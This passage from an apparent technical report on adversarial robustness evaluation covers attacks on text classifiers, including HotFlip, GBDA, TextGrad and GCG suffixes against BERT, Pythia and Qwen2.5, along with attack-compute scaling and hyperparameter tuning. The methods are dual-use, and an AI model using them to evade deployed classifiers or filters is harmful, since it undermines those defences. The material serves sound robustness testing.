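They also found a way to stop unsuccessful runs early. PGD with a fixed step size often ends up cycling between the same points on the edge of the perturbation budget. If the model is deterministic and the attack has no momentum, an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same moves forever. Stopping at the first repeat gave exactly the same robust accuracy as running 1,000 iterations, with up to 96 percent fewer iterations. The reduction varied widely between models, and on two of them the attack had not begun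 to cycle on most surviving images after 1,000 iterations.

If an evaluator hasn't detected a cycle, they can double K at a fixed α and see whether more recordings change label. Doubling K while keeping α = ε/K tests something different, because it halves the step size and leaves the maximum total distance αK unchanged. If doubling K at a fixed α doesn't raise the success rate and αK is well above 2ε, more iterations with the same settings are unlikely to help much, but a smaller step, a new starting point or another loss may still succeed.

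## Attacking text classifiers, where inputs are discrete

Unlike sensor readings, words can't change by small amounts. A text classifier looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its input. The gradient with respect to an embedding is easy to compute, but a step along that gradient almost never ends at another token's embedding.

### Why a gradient step rarely reaches a word

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier with a dictionary of 10,000 words, each represented by 128 coordinates. The valid inputs at each position were therefore about 10,000 isolated points in a 128-dimensional space. A typical PGD step ends between these points, where the model still computes an output but no text corresponds to the input.

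Rounding to the nearest word after each step doesn't help if the steps are small. Suppose the nearest word in the gradient's direction is a distance of 1 away. After a step of 0.1, the closest word is still the original, so rounding undoes the step, however many times the attack repeats it.

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, avoid this loop by letting the unrounded point keep moving until its nearest tokens form a sentence the attack has not produced before. In the example, that happens at the sixth step. They penalise the total distance the embeddings move, which favours changing only a few tokens, and reduce the penalty if the attack fails. They used a step size of 0.15 or 0.3, and the larger value changed more words, so step size in text can affect how many words an attack changes as well as how quickly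 it succeeds. The attack cut the accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model they had adapted to sort news stories into four topics, from 94.8 to 0.4 percent.

### What takes the place of ε

The simplest budget is the number of words or characters the attack may change. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) treats a limit of r swaps as an L0 budget of r. This budget must be a whole number. In a 20-word sentence, one word is 5 percent, so a smaller budget allows no change.

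A small number of edits doesn't guarantee a small change in meaning. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, point out that inserting the word "not" can negate a whole sentence.

Other attacks leave the original text intact and limit the number of tokens they add. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) looks for one short string that misleads a model on every input in a dataset. Lengthening the string makes the attack more effective but easier to notice, as increasing ε does for continuous signals.

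The third option is to define the budget with a similarity score. A separate neural network converts the original and altered texts to vectors, and the attack must keep their cosine similarity above a threshold such as 0.8. The attack can also penalize low similarity instead of imposing a hard limit. Either way, the budget depends on the network, so a threshold of 0.8 with one network may be stricter or looser than with another.

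Even a budget of one or two words allows too many replacements to test one by one. A 71-word review has about 710,000 possible single-word replacements from a 10,000-word dictionary, and about 250 billion possible pairs of replacements. Gradients are still useful because they narrow this search.

### Matching the gradient's direction to a dictionary word

Papernot and colleagues' attack on the film-review classifier works as follows:

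1. Choose a word in the review.
2. Use the Jacobian to find, for each of the word's 128 coordinates, whether an increase or a decrease would lower the score of the current label.
3. Replace the word with the dictionary entry whose difference from it best matches those signs.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, return to instruction 1.

The published algorithm doesn't specify how to choose the word, and it uses the Jacobian of the original review throughout, even after several replacements. The match in instruction 3 is also approximate. If the signs behaved like coin tosses, an average dictionary word would match 64 of the 128 coordinates and the best of 10,000 would match about 85, so even the best replacement would move about a third of the coordinates the wrong way.

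The algorithm has no fixed perturbation budget. It replaces words until the label changes, so the number of replaced words is a result of the attack, as in a minimum-norm attack. Each iteration replaces one word, and the dictionary determines the step size, which is how far the embedding moves.

The attack changed an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13 percent of the average length of 71.06 words, and the model misclassified all 2,000 reviews. Since the algorithm stops only when it succeeds, the average number of changed words is more informative than the 100 percent success rate. Papernot and colleagues had trained the model on these same reviews. Before the attack, it classified all of them correctly but only 78.21 percent of the test reviews, so it had overfitted. Its margins on unseen reviews may well have been smaller, in which case fewer changes would have been enough.

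One altered review began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one" instead of "I wouldn't rent this one". A reader would probably still take it as negative, but nine strongly positive words in a 71-word review could make its sentiment unclear. Papernot and colleagues didn't ask people to label the altered reviews, and they left grammar and meaning to future work.

### Optimising a distribution over tokens

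Guo and colleagues avoid the gaps between word embeddings by optimising token probabilities instead. Their attack, GBDA, uses a table of scores with a row for each text position and a column for each vocabulary token. A softmax turns each row into probabilities. At each position, the classifier receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, so its loss is a smooth function of the scores.

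An average of many embeddings is not a word either, so the attack has to keep most of each row's weight on one token. It does this with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and divides them by a temperature before applying the softmax. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, but the attack can still compute a gradient. After the optimisation, the attack draws up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one the classifier mislabels.

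The loss combines three terms:

margin loss + λ₁ · (unlikelihood of the text) + λ₂ · (1 − similarity to the original)

The attack uses one language model to compute both the unlikelihood and the similarity. The weight λ₂ acts as a soft budget, with lower values permitting larger changes. Guo and colleagues chose it from a range of 20 to 200 using held-out data. The attack doesn't cap the number of changed words, so the resulting accuracy doesn't correspond to any fixed budget.

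The step size is the learning rate of the Adam optimiser, 0.3, and the number of iterations is 100. These settings have to satisfy something like the condition αK ≥ ε. Each original token starts with a score of 12 or 15, and every other token starts at 0. Adam typically moves a score by at most about 0.3 per iteration, so if the original token's score falls while another token's rises, the gap closes by about 0.6 per iteration. The other token needs about 20 iterations to catch up from 12 and about 25 from 15. A run of ten iterations would leave most of the text unchanged, however fragile the classifier was.

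GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1 to 2.5 percent on news topics and from 93.0 to 3.0 percent on film reviews. Each test used 1,000 texts. The attack can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, and it takes about 20 seconds per text.

Text attacks can also fail because the same letters can split into tokens in more than one way. GBDA might produce "jui" and "cy", which the classifier's tokeniser would split as "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues therefore convert every result to plain text and tokenise it again before counting it as a success.

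Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, combine a similar relaxation with a hard budget. A language model proposes substitutes for each token. The attack then optimises the probability of changing each position and the probability of each substitute. At every iteration it samples 20 discrete texts, averages their gradients, takes a step, and projects the probabilities back so that the expected number of changes stays within the budget. This is PGD with a word count as the budget. Against BERT on short film reviews, success rose with the share of words the attack could change:

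| Share of words | TextGrad | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.6% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 27.5% |
| 15% | 77.7% | 39.8% |
| 20% | 88.7% | 49.7% |
| 25% | 93.5% | 56.1% |
| 30% | 95.8% | 60.0% |

HotFlip needed a perturbation budget of 30 percent to reach about the same attack success as TextGrad did with slightly over 10 percent. TextGrad's success also rose with the number of iterations, and five iterations were enough to beat the best attack that didn't use gradients on all five datasets.

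The same study, by Hou and colleagues, shows why an evaluator shouldn't just perturb the embeddings without finding real words to substitute. Classifiers trained on PGD perturbations of the embeddings kept only 10 percent accuracy under TextGrad, compared with 6 percent for an ordinary model. Training on TextGrad's altered texts raised accuracy under attack to 51 percent, but lowered accuracy on clean text from 93 to 80 percent.

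### Using gradients to shortlist token swaps

HotFlip keeps the text discrete throughout and uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each possible swap. If g is the gradient of the loss at one position, replacing token a with token b changes the loss by approximately

g · (e_b − e_a)

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. In a two-dimensional example, let g be (0.5, −0.2) and the current word's embedding (0.3, 0.1). A candidate at (0.9, 0.4) has an estimated effect of 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.24. A candidate at (0.4, 0.0) has an estimated effect of only 0.07. HotFlip prefers the first candidate. The sign-matching rule from 2016 would choose the second, because it moves both coordinates the right way, even though it barely moves.

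One forward and one backward pass can estimate the effects of all 710,000 single-word swaps in the earlier review. But the estimates are linear and a swap is not a small step, so the actual effect can be quite different. HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each swap and uses beam search, which keeps several promising partial solutions instead of only the best one.

The budget r is the maximum number of swaps. Each iteration makes one swap, so r is also the maximum number of iterations. There is no step size to tune, but the evaluator can widen the beam, which increases computation proportionally.

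Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip mainly to change single characters, against a news classifier that combined convolutional layers with an LSTM. With a beam of 10 and a budget of 10 percent of the characters, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of texts, counting only errors made with at least 90 percent confidence. At a 50 percent confidence threshold, it changed 4.18 percent of the characters on average. Training on HotFlip's examples lowered the attack's success rate from 98 to 69 percent, while training on perturbed character embeddings lowered it only to 87 percent, which agrees with Hou and colleagues' result.

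Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack from 2023, also checks the linear estimate by running the classifier on candidate token swaps. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) uses GCG to append ten tokens to each text. At each iteration, the attack uses the gradient to shortlist 256 substitutes for each of the ten tokens. It then tests 128 single-token swaps drawn from this list and keeps the best one.

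In GCG, the budget is the ten tokens of the added suffix, however many iterations the attack runs. Each iteration changes at most one token, so revising the whole suffix takes at least ten iterations. After two iterations, at least eight of the ten tokens are still the arbitrary ones from the start.

Results from 2026 differ on whether gradient guidance is an advantage. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, compared three attacks. A2T uses gradients to decide which words to replace, BAE takes its substitutes from a language model, and their own GAversary is a genetic algorithm that needs only the classifier's output scores. On short film reviews, a convolutional classifier with 76.8 percent accuracy gave these results:

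| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 44.3% | 13.7% | 16 |
| BAE | 27.6% | 12.9% | 59 |
| GAversary | 5.8% | 21.4% | 92 |

The order was the same for an LSTM and BERT. GAversary changed far more words than A2T and made almost six times as many queries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of gradients. Hou and colleagues' figures for TextGrad suggest that a difference of several percentage points in the share of changed words can matter a lot.

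*WADBERT* (2026) found the opposite order in tests on a BERT-based classifier that detects malicious web requests. A version of A2T that takes its substitutes from a language model had the highest success rate on both datasets, ahead of BAE and three other black-box methods. This suggests that the source of the substitutes may matter as much as the gradient.

### How success grows with attack compute

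Howe and colleagues made the most systematic study of iteration count for text classifiers. They adapted ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, to classification. Each model learned a task from 20,000 examples. The six tasks were detecting spam, judging the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, deciding which of two conversations was more helpful, deciding which was more harmless, and two simple comparisons, one of passwords and one of word lengths.

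As the attack ran for longer, success rose smoothly in every family, on every task and with every attack they tried. They describe the relation in terms of odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute spent on the attack, their fit is

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c · κᵃ

where c and a are constants that they estimate for each model and task. On a plot of log odds against log compute, this is a straight line with slope a.

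If a = 0.5, four times the compute doubles the odds, because 4 to the power 0.5 is 2. Starting from a success rate of 10 percent, where the odds are 1 to 9, the formula gives:

| Compute | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.11 | 10% |
| 4× | 0.22 | 18% |
| 16× | 0.44 | 31% |
| 64× | 0.89 | 47% |
| 256× | 1.78 | 64% |
| 6,561× | 9 | 90% |

Doubling the odds of success nearly doubles the success rate when success is rare, and roughly halves the failure rate when success is common. Raising the success rate from 98 to 99 percent takes about four times the compute, as does raising it from 1 to 2 percent.

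Each GCG iteration on a given model takes about the same amount of compute, so four times the compute allows about four times as many iterations. The success rate rises with more iterations, so an evaluator who reports only the result at ten iterations leaves out how quickly it would grow.

The formula allows success to approach 100 percent, but a real attack may have a lower ceiling. If no string of ten tokens can change the label of some texts, success must level off below 100 percent, at a point the fit can't predict. Howe and colleagues also warn that the fitted lines can mislead. For Qwen2.5 on the harmlessness task, the larger models appeared to resist extra compute better, but the linear fit across model sizes suggested the opposite.

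### Model size and adversarial training

Larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB reviews, ten iterations of GCG succeeded almost 100 percent of the time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20 percent against the largest, with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia model than against the 124-million-parameter one. Size made no visible difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger models seemed harder to attack on IMDB and harmlessness but not on spam.

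These success rates aren't comparable between tasks, because Howe and colleagues used ten iterations on some and two on others to keep the results away from 0 and 100 percent. Larger Pythia models needed more iterations to reach a given success rate, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. Each iteration takes more computation on a larger model, so attacking the larger models always took more computation in total.

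Adversarial training had a more reliable effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more texts, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. They raised the number of GCG iterations from 8 to 64 during training because the early attacks soon stopped working. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent after five rounds, and accuracy on clean text held steady or improved.

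More attack compute still raised success against adversarially trained models, but from a lower starting point. Before adversarial training, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time against Pythia on spam classification. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

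Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size, an attacker could keep a 2 percent success rate by less than doubling their compute each time the defender doubled theirs. Larger models started from a better position, which might eventually favour the defender if the trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

The protection depended on where the added tokens went. Models trained against suffixes also resisted a longer GCG run and a different suffix attack. When the ten tokens came 90 percent of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably stayed robust, although Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that rank or score texts. Stronger training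 on HotFlip's swaps consistently improved resistance to other word swaps, but it didn't reliably help against inserted content. Anyone reporting a robustness figure for text should therefore state which positions the attack could change and whether it could add tokens.

### Does the true label survive?

Changing a single word in a text can change its correct label, whereas with sensor data a small enough ε largely ensures that the correct label stays the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie", which they would expect to change the model's prediction.

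Some published successes have this problem. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", which arguably removes the contradiction that made the original label correct. In another case, the model classifies questions by the type of answer they require. The attack changed "How can I get" to "When can I get", and the model then predicted a numerical answer, which is reasonable for a question about time.

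The safest method is to design the task so that the attack can't change the correct answer. Howe and colleagues' password prompt tells the model to ignore anything after the user's password, so no suffix can change whether the two passwords match. The word-length prompt has a similar instruction. For the other four tasks, they checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand.

Character changes are also fairly safe, because people can read through misspellings. Ebrahimi and colleagues had at least three crowd workers label each of 600 news texts, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49 percent on the originals and 85.71 percent on the altered texts, while the classifier misclassified every altered text.

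Word changes need stricter rules, which can eliminate most of the possible substitutions. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words, they required each replacement word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and they excluded common function words. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 successful examples, 2 percent of the sentences that the model had classified correctly. HotFlip's much higher success rates in Hou and colleagues' table come from a different model and larger budgets, so the rules explain only part of the difference.

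Many studies rely on automatic similarity scores instead. Guo et al. and Sadrizadeh et al. report scores above 0.8 in most or all of their tests. Such scores tend to miss small but decisive changes. Singh et al. saw attacks replace "Melbourne" with other Australian cities, because names that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. In *WADBERT*'s tests, web requests altered by one attack had average similarities of 0.92 and 0.97, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a request is still valid or still malicious. If the change disables the malicious part, the classifier is right to label the request harmless.

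In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphrasing model to produce adversarial texts, using the classifier's confidence but not its gradients. Every text had to pass automatic checks for similarity to the original (a threshold of 0.8), contradiction with it and grammatical acceptability. They applied the same conditions to existing word-replacement attacks. In a small human check on financial news, only 59 percent of the paraphraser's successful texts and 50 percent of those from the strongest word-replacement attack kept their true label.

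That is enough to change which attack looks stronger. The reported success rates on financial news were 88.1 percent for the paraphraser and 91.2 percent for the word-replacement attack. Multiplying each by its share of preserved labels gives about 52 and 46 percent. The correction is rough because the human sample was small and the paraphraser often found several adversarial texts for the same original, only some of which may have been valid. Roth and colleagues add that label-preservation rates depend heavily on the human judges' instructions and strictness, so rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

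## Tuning the attack's hyperparameters

The best loss, step size and number of iterations differ between classifiers, so an evaluator has to search for them on each new model. Gowal and colleagues suggest starting values for PGD but stress that every case needs its own tuning.

### A tuning procedure

An evaluator can keep the search affordable by working in this order:

1. Choose the norm, the time steps the attack may alter, and a grid of values for ε, all from the application.
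2. Set aside validation sequences that are in neither the training set nor the test set.
3. At a middle value of ε, compare losses, optimisers and step sizes on the validation sequences, with one start per sequence.
4. Increase K with the best settings until the success rate levels off.
5. Spend the remaining compute on restarts.
6. Freeze all the settings and attack the test set.

Raising the number of iterations, K, before adding restarts is a sensible default, because runs that are too short tend to fail from every starting point. This extends Gowal and colleagues' rule of tuning before adding restarts. They say that more iterations and more restarts are both worthwhile if compute is unlimited, but that the right trade-off is unclear when it is limited.

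### Why ε is not a tuning parameter

The budget ε is part of the test's definition, because the test measures how often a disturbance of that size can change the label. Suppose an evaluator raises ε until the attack succeeds on 90 percent of recordings, which takes 0.3 for model A and 0.1 for model B. Both models then have the same success rate, although the attack on A needed three times the disturbance. The evaluator can report the ε needed to reach 90 percent as a finding, as in evaluations with minimum-norm attacks, but should not present the 90 percent as a measurement, because it was chosen in advance.

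The same applies to any setting that changes which perturbations are acceptable, such as the list of time steps the attack may alter. Penalty weights are easy to overlook, but they act as soft budgets in the time-series attack SGM and the text attack GBDA, so lowering them raises the success rate partly by allowing larger changes. An evaluator can still tune the weight if a result must also satisfy a fixed limit to count as a success.

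### Adjusting the step size when ε changes

A step size that suits one budget can be far too small or too large for another. Suppose an evaluator tunes PGD at ε = 0.08 and settles on α = 0.02 and K = 20, for a total reach of 0.4. At ε = 0.8, that reach is only half the budget, while at ε = 0.01 each step is twice the budget.

Keeping the ratio α/ε constant solves both problems. Scionis and colleagues built a version of Auto-PGD that changes ε during the run and scales α by the same factor.

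Scaling the step size α with the budget ε doesn't guarantee the best step at every budget, because the loss may bend at a fixed distance from the original recording. In the earlier example where half the readings turned at 0.05, a step of ε/4 failed at ε = 0.38, but a step of ε/10 succeeded. The evaluator should therefore scale α by default and retune it at the smallest and largest budgets.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tunes attacks on embeddings and tests both step sizes that scale with ε and fixed ones. With five iterations, its candidates for PGD are ε/5, 2ε/5, 0.001 and 0.002. At ε = 0.005, the scaled and fixed candidates are the same two values. At ε = 0.02, five steps of 0.001 cover only a quarter of the budget, while five steps of ε/5 cover all of it.

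### What the validation sequences are for

Tuning an attack on the test set is less harmful than tuning a classifier on it. An adversarial example fools the classifier however the evaluator found it, so extra tuning can only bring measured robust accuracy closer to the true value. Using a separate validation set still makes comparisons between attacks fair, because an attack tuned on the test sequences has an advantage over one that wasn't. It also shows how well the frozen settings work on new sequences.

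The best score in a search usually overstates that setting's true success rate slightly. Suppose 15 settings each have a true success rate of 60 percent, and the evaluator tries them all on the same 50 validation sequences. If the results were independent, the best setting would score about 72 percent on average. The real inflation is smaller because the settings tend to fail on the same sequences.

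When a classifier labels overlapping windows, the evaluator should split the data by recording so that almost identical windows don't appear in both sets. Recordings from the same patient or machine may also belong in the same set.

### Rules of thumb, grids and automated search

Rules of thumb such as α = ε/4 or ε/10 need no search, but none of them works best on every model. A grid shows which settings the evaluator tried. If the best one lies at the edge of the range, the range is probably too narrow. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (ICML 2026) used a PGD grid that combined 100, 200 or 300 iterations with step sizes of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1.0.

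Running the 15 combinations in such a grid separately takes 3,000 gradient evaluations per sequence. But with a fixed step size and the same starting point, a run of 300 iterations passes through every point that the shorter runs would visit. Five long runs that record the label at iterations 100, 200 and 300 therefore give all 15 results with only 1,500 evaluations.

Each added setting multiplies the size of a grid search, so five values for each of four settings make 625 combinations. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* instead tunes in phases, fixing the winner of each phase before starting the next. This needs fewer runs, but an early winner may work poorly with a later choice. The paper also selects settings by successful attacks per second, which suits a study of fast attacks. An evaluator who wants the worst case should select by success rate for a fixed amount of compute,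 because a fast attack can achieve many successes per second while missing the harder sequences.

Automated search uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Bayesian optimisation, a common form, fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tries a setting that looks promising or poorly explored.

### HO-FMN

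Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, applied Bayesian optimisation to the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). FMN adjusts its own limit, ε, as it runs:

1. Start with no perturbation and no limit on its size.
2. If the current perturbation changes the label, lower ε to slightly below the smallest successful size. Otherwise, raise ε slightly.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss and move the perturbation one step of size α.
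4. Bring the perturbation back within ε and the input back within its valid range.
5. Repeat from instruction 2 for K iterations, then return the smallest perturbation that changed the label.

The adjustments to ε start at 5 percent and shrink during the run. Suppose a recording needs a change of 0.15 and the attack first succeeds at 0.20. While the adjustment is about 5 percent, ε falls through 0.19, 0.181, 0.171, 0.163 and 0.155 to 0.147. The attack fails there, so ε rises to 0.154. Smaller adjustments later in the run narrow this oscillation around 0.15.

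The original FMN uses the margin loss, plain gradient descent and a step size that decays along a cosine curve. Mura and colleagues made each of these adjustable, with a choice of three losses (cross-entropy, margin and DLR) and three optimisers (gradient descent, Adam and its variant AdaMax). Gradient descent could use either the cosine schedule or one that cuts the step size when the loss stops improving. This gives 12 configurations, each with four to six numerical settings to tune, including the initial step size.

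For each model and configuration, the search works as follows:

1. Run FMN with eight settings spread across the search range, and record the median size of the perturbations each one finds.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the median for any other setting and gives the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. Try the setting with the greatest expected improvement, given that uncertainty.
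4. Add the result, refit the model, and continue until there have been 32 trials.
5. Keep the setting with the smallest median.

The median is a convenient target because it is the budget at which half the inputs are misclassified, and a few very resistant inputs can't distort it. After ranking the 12 configurations, Mura and colleagues ran the best three on 1,000 separate test images.

On each of 12 image classifiers trained to resist attacks, the configuration that ranked first in tuning lowered measured robust accuracy compared with FMN's default settings. The drop ranged from 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points and averaged 2.6. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy fell from 63.5 to 59.6 percent.

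HO-FMN's advantage over Auto-PGD, which needs no tuning, was less clear. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN was stronger on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models and on all three ImageNet models. However, the CIFAR-10 count relies on choosing the best of three configurations after seeing the test results. With only the first-ranked configuration, HO-FMN was stronger than the better of two Auto-PGD versions on four of the nine CIFAR-10 models, weaker on four and equal on one.

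The best settings varied greatly. On one model, gradient descent with the cosine schedule worked best with an initial step size of 0.30 under the DLR loss and 0.039 under cross-entropy. This is a reason to tune loss and step size together. However, the two medians were almost equal, so the exact values may not have mattered much. Six of the 36 step sizes that Mura and colleagues list are at the edge of their search range, so a wider range might have given slightly stronger attacks.

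A search of 32 trials for one configuration took about 263 seconds on one graphics card, including about 240 seconds running the attack. Searching all 12 configurations would take nearly an hour. Once tuned, the attack found a median perturbation of 0.053 for a batch of 128 images in about five seconds. Auto-PGD, which had to search for the smallest successful budget by repeated halving, took about 15 seconds to reach 0.054. If the timings are comparable, the tuned attack saves enough time to make up for tuning a single configuration after roughly 27 batches, or 3,500 images. For a test set of a few hundred recordings, a small grid search or an attack without tuning may be faster.

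### Which settings deserve the effort

*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, suggests starting with the loss. It tuned FMN on 100 images for each of nine models. Across all combinations of optimiser and schedule, average robust accuracy was between 64 and 68 percent with the margin loss and between 83 and 96 percent with cross-entropy. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have greatly overestimated the models' robustness, however carefully they tuned the other settings.

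The gap probably depends on the details of the attack as well as the loss. In the 2024 version, which uses sign steps, cross-entropy appeared among the best three configurations on two of the nine CIFAR-10 models, while DLR was in the first-ranked configuration on all nine. Mura and colleagues think DLR succeeds because it doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores, which makes the step size easier to tune.

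Fine-tuning an already good step-size schedule helps much less. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) used the automated search library Optuna to tune the checkpoints at which their attack may halve its step size. They started from Auto-PGD's checkpoints and ran 100 trials on each of five image models. For a 100-iteration run, they moved the first checkpoint from iteration 22 to 43, so the attack keeps its large initial step almost twice as long.

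With the margin loss, the new checkpoints changed robust accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points, and on one model the attack became slightly weaker. With DLR, the largest improvement was 0.21 points. None of the other listed checkpoint sets improved on the original by as much as 0.3 points. In Rajhans and Khawarey's test on network traffic, by contrast, the best and worst fixed step sizes differed by about ten points. Once an evaluator has a suitable loss and a step size of roughly the right order, further compute is probably more useful for iterations and restarts than for tuning the exact schedule.

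### Comparing attacks at equal cost

An attack can look stronger than another just because it uses more computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives every attack the same limit of 2,000 queries per image. Each forward pass and each backward pass counts as one query, so the limit allows about 1,000 ordinary PGD iterations. The software wraps the model to count queries, stops the attack at the limit and keeps the best adversarial example found. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, it also searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds, and the queries used in that search count toward the limit.

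Their score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best results of all the attacks they tested. For each image, they take the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. These values give the best known curve of robust accuracy against ε. The score is

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the accuracy on clean inputs and ε₀ is the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best known curve. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 1.

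The smallest label-changing perturbations for the five recordings from the start of the report are 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.3 and 0.6. If a weaker attack finds 0, 0.06, 0.15 and 0.4 for the first four and fails on the last, its optimality can be calculated from the areas under the two curves. Each area is the average perturbation, with a failure counted as ε₀ = 0.6, so A* is 0.214 for the best known curve and A is 0.242 for the weaker attack. Clean accuracy is 0.8, so ρε₀ is 0.48. The weaker attack's optimality is therefore (0.48 − 0.242)/(0.48 − 0.214), or 89 percent. This score is too high if every attack used to build the best known curve missed a smaller perturbation, because A* is then too large.

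Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found large differences between versions of the same attack. Under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the original Auto-PGD code had an optimality of 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library had only 26 percent. ART's version used five random starts instead of one, so it used up its queries on restarts at large budgets before it could try smaller ones. Restarts can therefore weaken an attack if they take up queries that would be more useful elsewhere.

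On ImageNet with an L∞ budget, one version of Auto-PGD scored 97 percent and another scored 39.1 percent. Cinà and colleagues note that the first used the DLR loss by default and the second used cross-entropy. They ran all the attacks with default settings, so their ranking may understate an attack that benefits from tuning.

None of the attacks that ranked first for any norm used a fixed step size. But BIM, a much simpler attack, reached 94.6 percent on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ budget, compared with 97.6 percent for the best attack. A carefully implemented simple attack can also do much better than a faulty implementation of a more advanced one.

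### Dividing one budget among several attacks

No attack in AttackBench matched the best known result everywhere, which suggests combining several. In their July 2026 paper, Scionis and colleagues divide a fixed number of queries among a pool of minimum-norm attacks, with a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For every attack, calculate how much a larger allocation would raise the ensemble's average optimality, and divide the gain by the number of extra queries.
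3. Make the change with the largest gain per query.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or no change helps.

The algorithm adds queries where they raise optimality the most per query. For example, it would choose 100 more queries for one attack that raise optimality by 0.3 points (0.003 per query) over 400 more for another that raise it by 0.8 points (0.002 per query). Each run can receive at most 1,000 queries, and an attack can have restarts only if its main run is already in the ensemble.

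For L∞ budgets, the algorithm produced these allocations (PDPGD is another minimum-norm attack):

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, main run | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, restarts | 100 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, targeted | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD with DLR, main run | 700 | 700 | 700 |
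| Auto-PGD with DLR, restarts | 1,700 | 3,500 | 3,600 |
| PDPGD, main run | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| PDPGD, restarts | 0 | 0 | 2,700 |

Restarts take 45 percent of the smallest query budget and 70 percent or more of the larger two, while the main Auto-PGD runs stay at 700 queries, or about 350 iterations. This agrees with the advice to make single runs long enough before adding restarts. Even the smallest ensemble uses three different attacks, so combining attacks seems useful even when queries are limited. The pattern was different under an L2 perturbation budget, where targeted runs received more queries than restarts did at the 12,000-query budget.

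Scionis and colleagues chose the ensemble's query allocations on 17 image models and tested them on 13 others. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two sets. Raising the L∞ budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries increased average optimality only from 99.29 to 99.57 percent. For L∞ attacks at the standard benchmark's ε, AutoAttack was stronger than the ensemble by 0.2 points of robust accuracy on average, using at most 6,691 queries. The ensemble's advantage is that it estimates the whole curve across values of ε. For L2 attacks, it was also stronger than AutoAttack at the benchmark's ε, by 1.5 points on average.

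### Applying this to sequences

The results for HO-FMN, AttackBench, the Optuna search and the ensembles all come from image classifiers. The time-series and embedding examples above use simpler grids and phases. Cinà and colleagues say their method could be adapted to other domains, and counting queries and minimising the median perturbation don't require images. The numerical settings are less likely to carry over. In a recurrent network, for example, the gradient may fade toward the start of the recording, which could change the best step size or make restarts less useful.

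When channels have separate budgets, a minimum-norm attack also needs a measure of perturbation size that accounts for them. One option is to divide each change by its channel's budget and minimise the largest ratio. For example, if temperature may change by 0.5 °C and pressure by 0.02 bar, a perturbation of 0.25 °C and 0.015 bar has ratios of 0.5 and 0.75, so its size is 0.75.

### An allocation for 10,000 gradient evaluations

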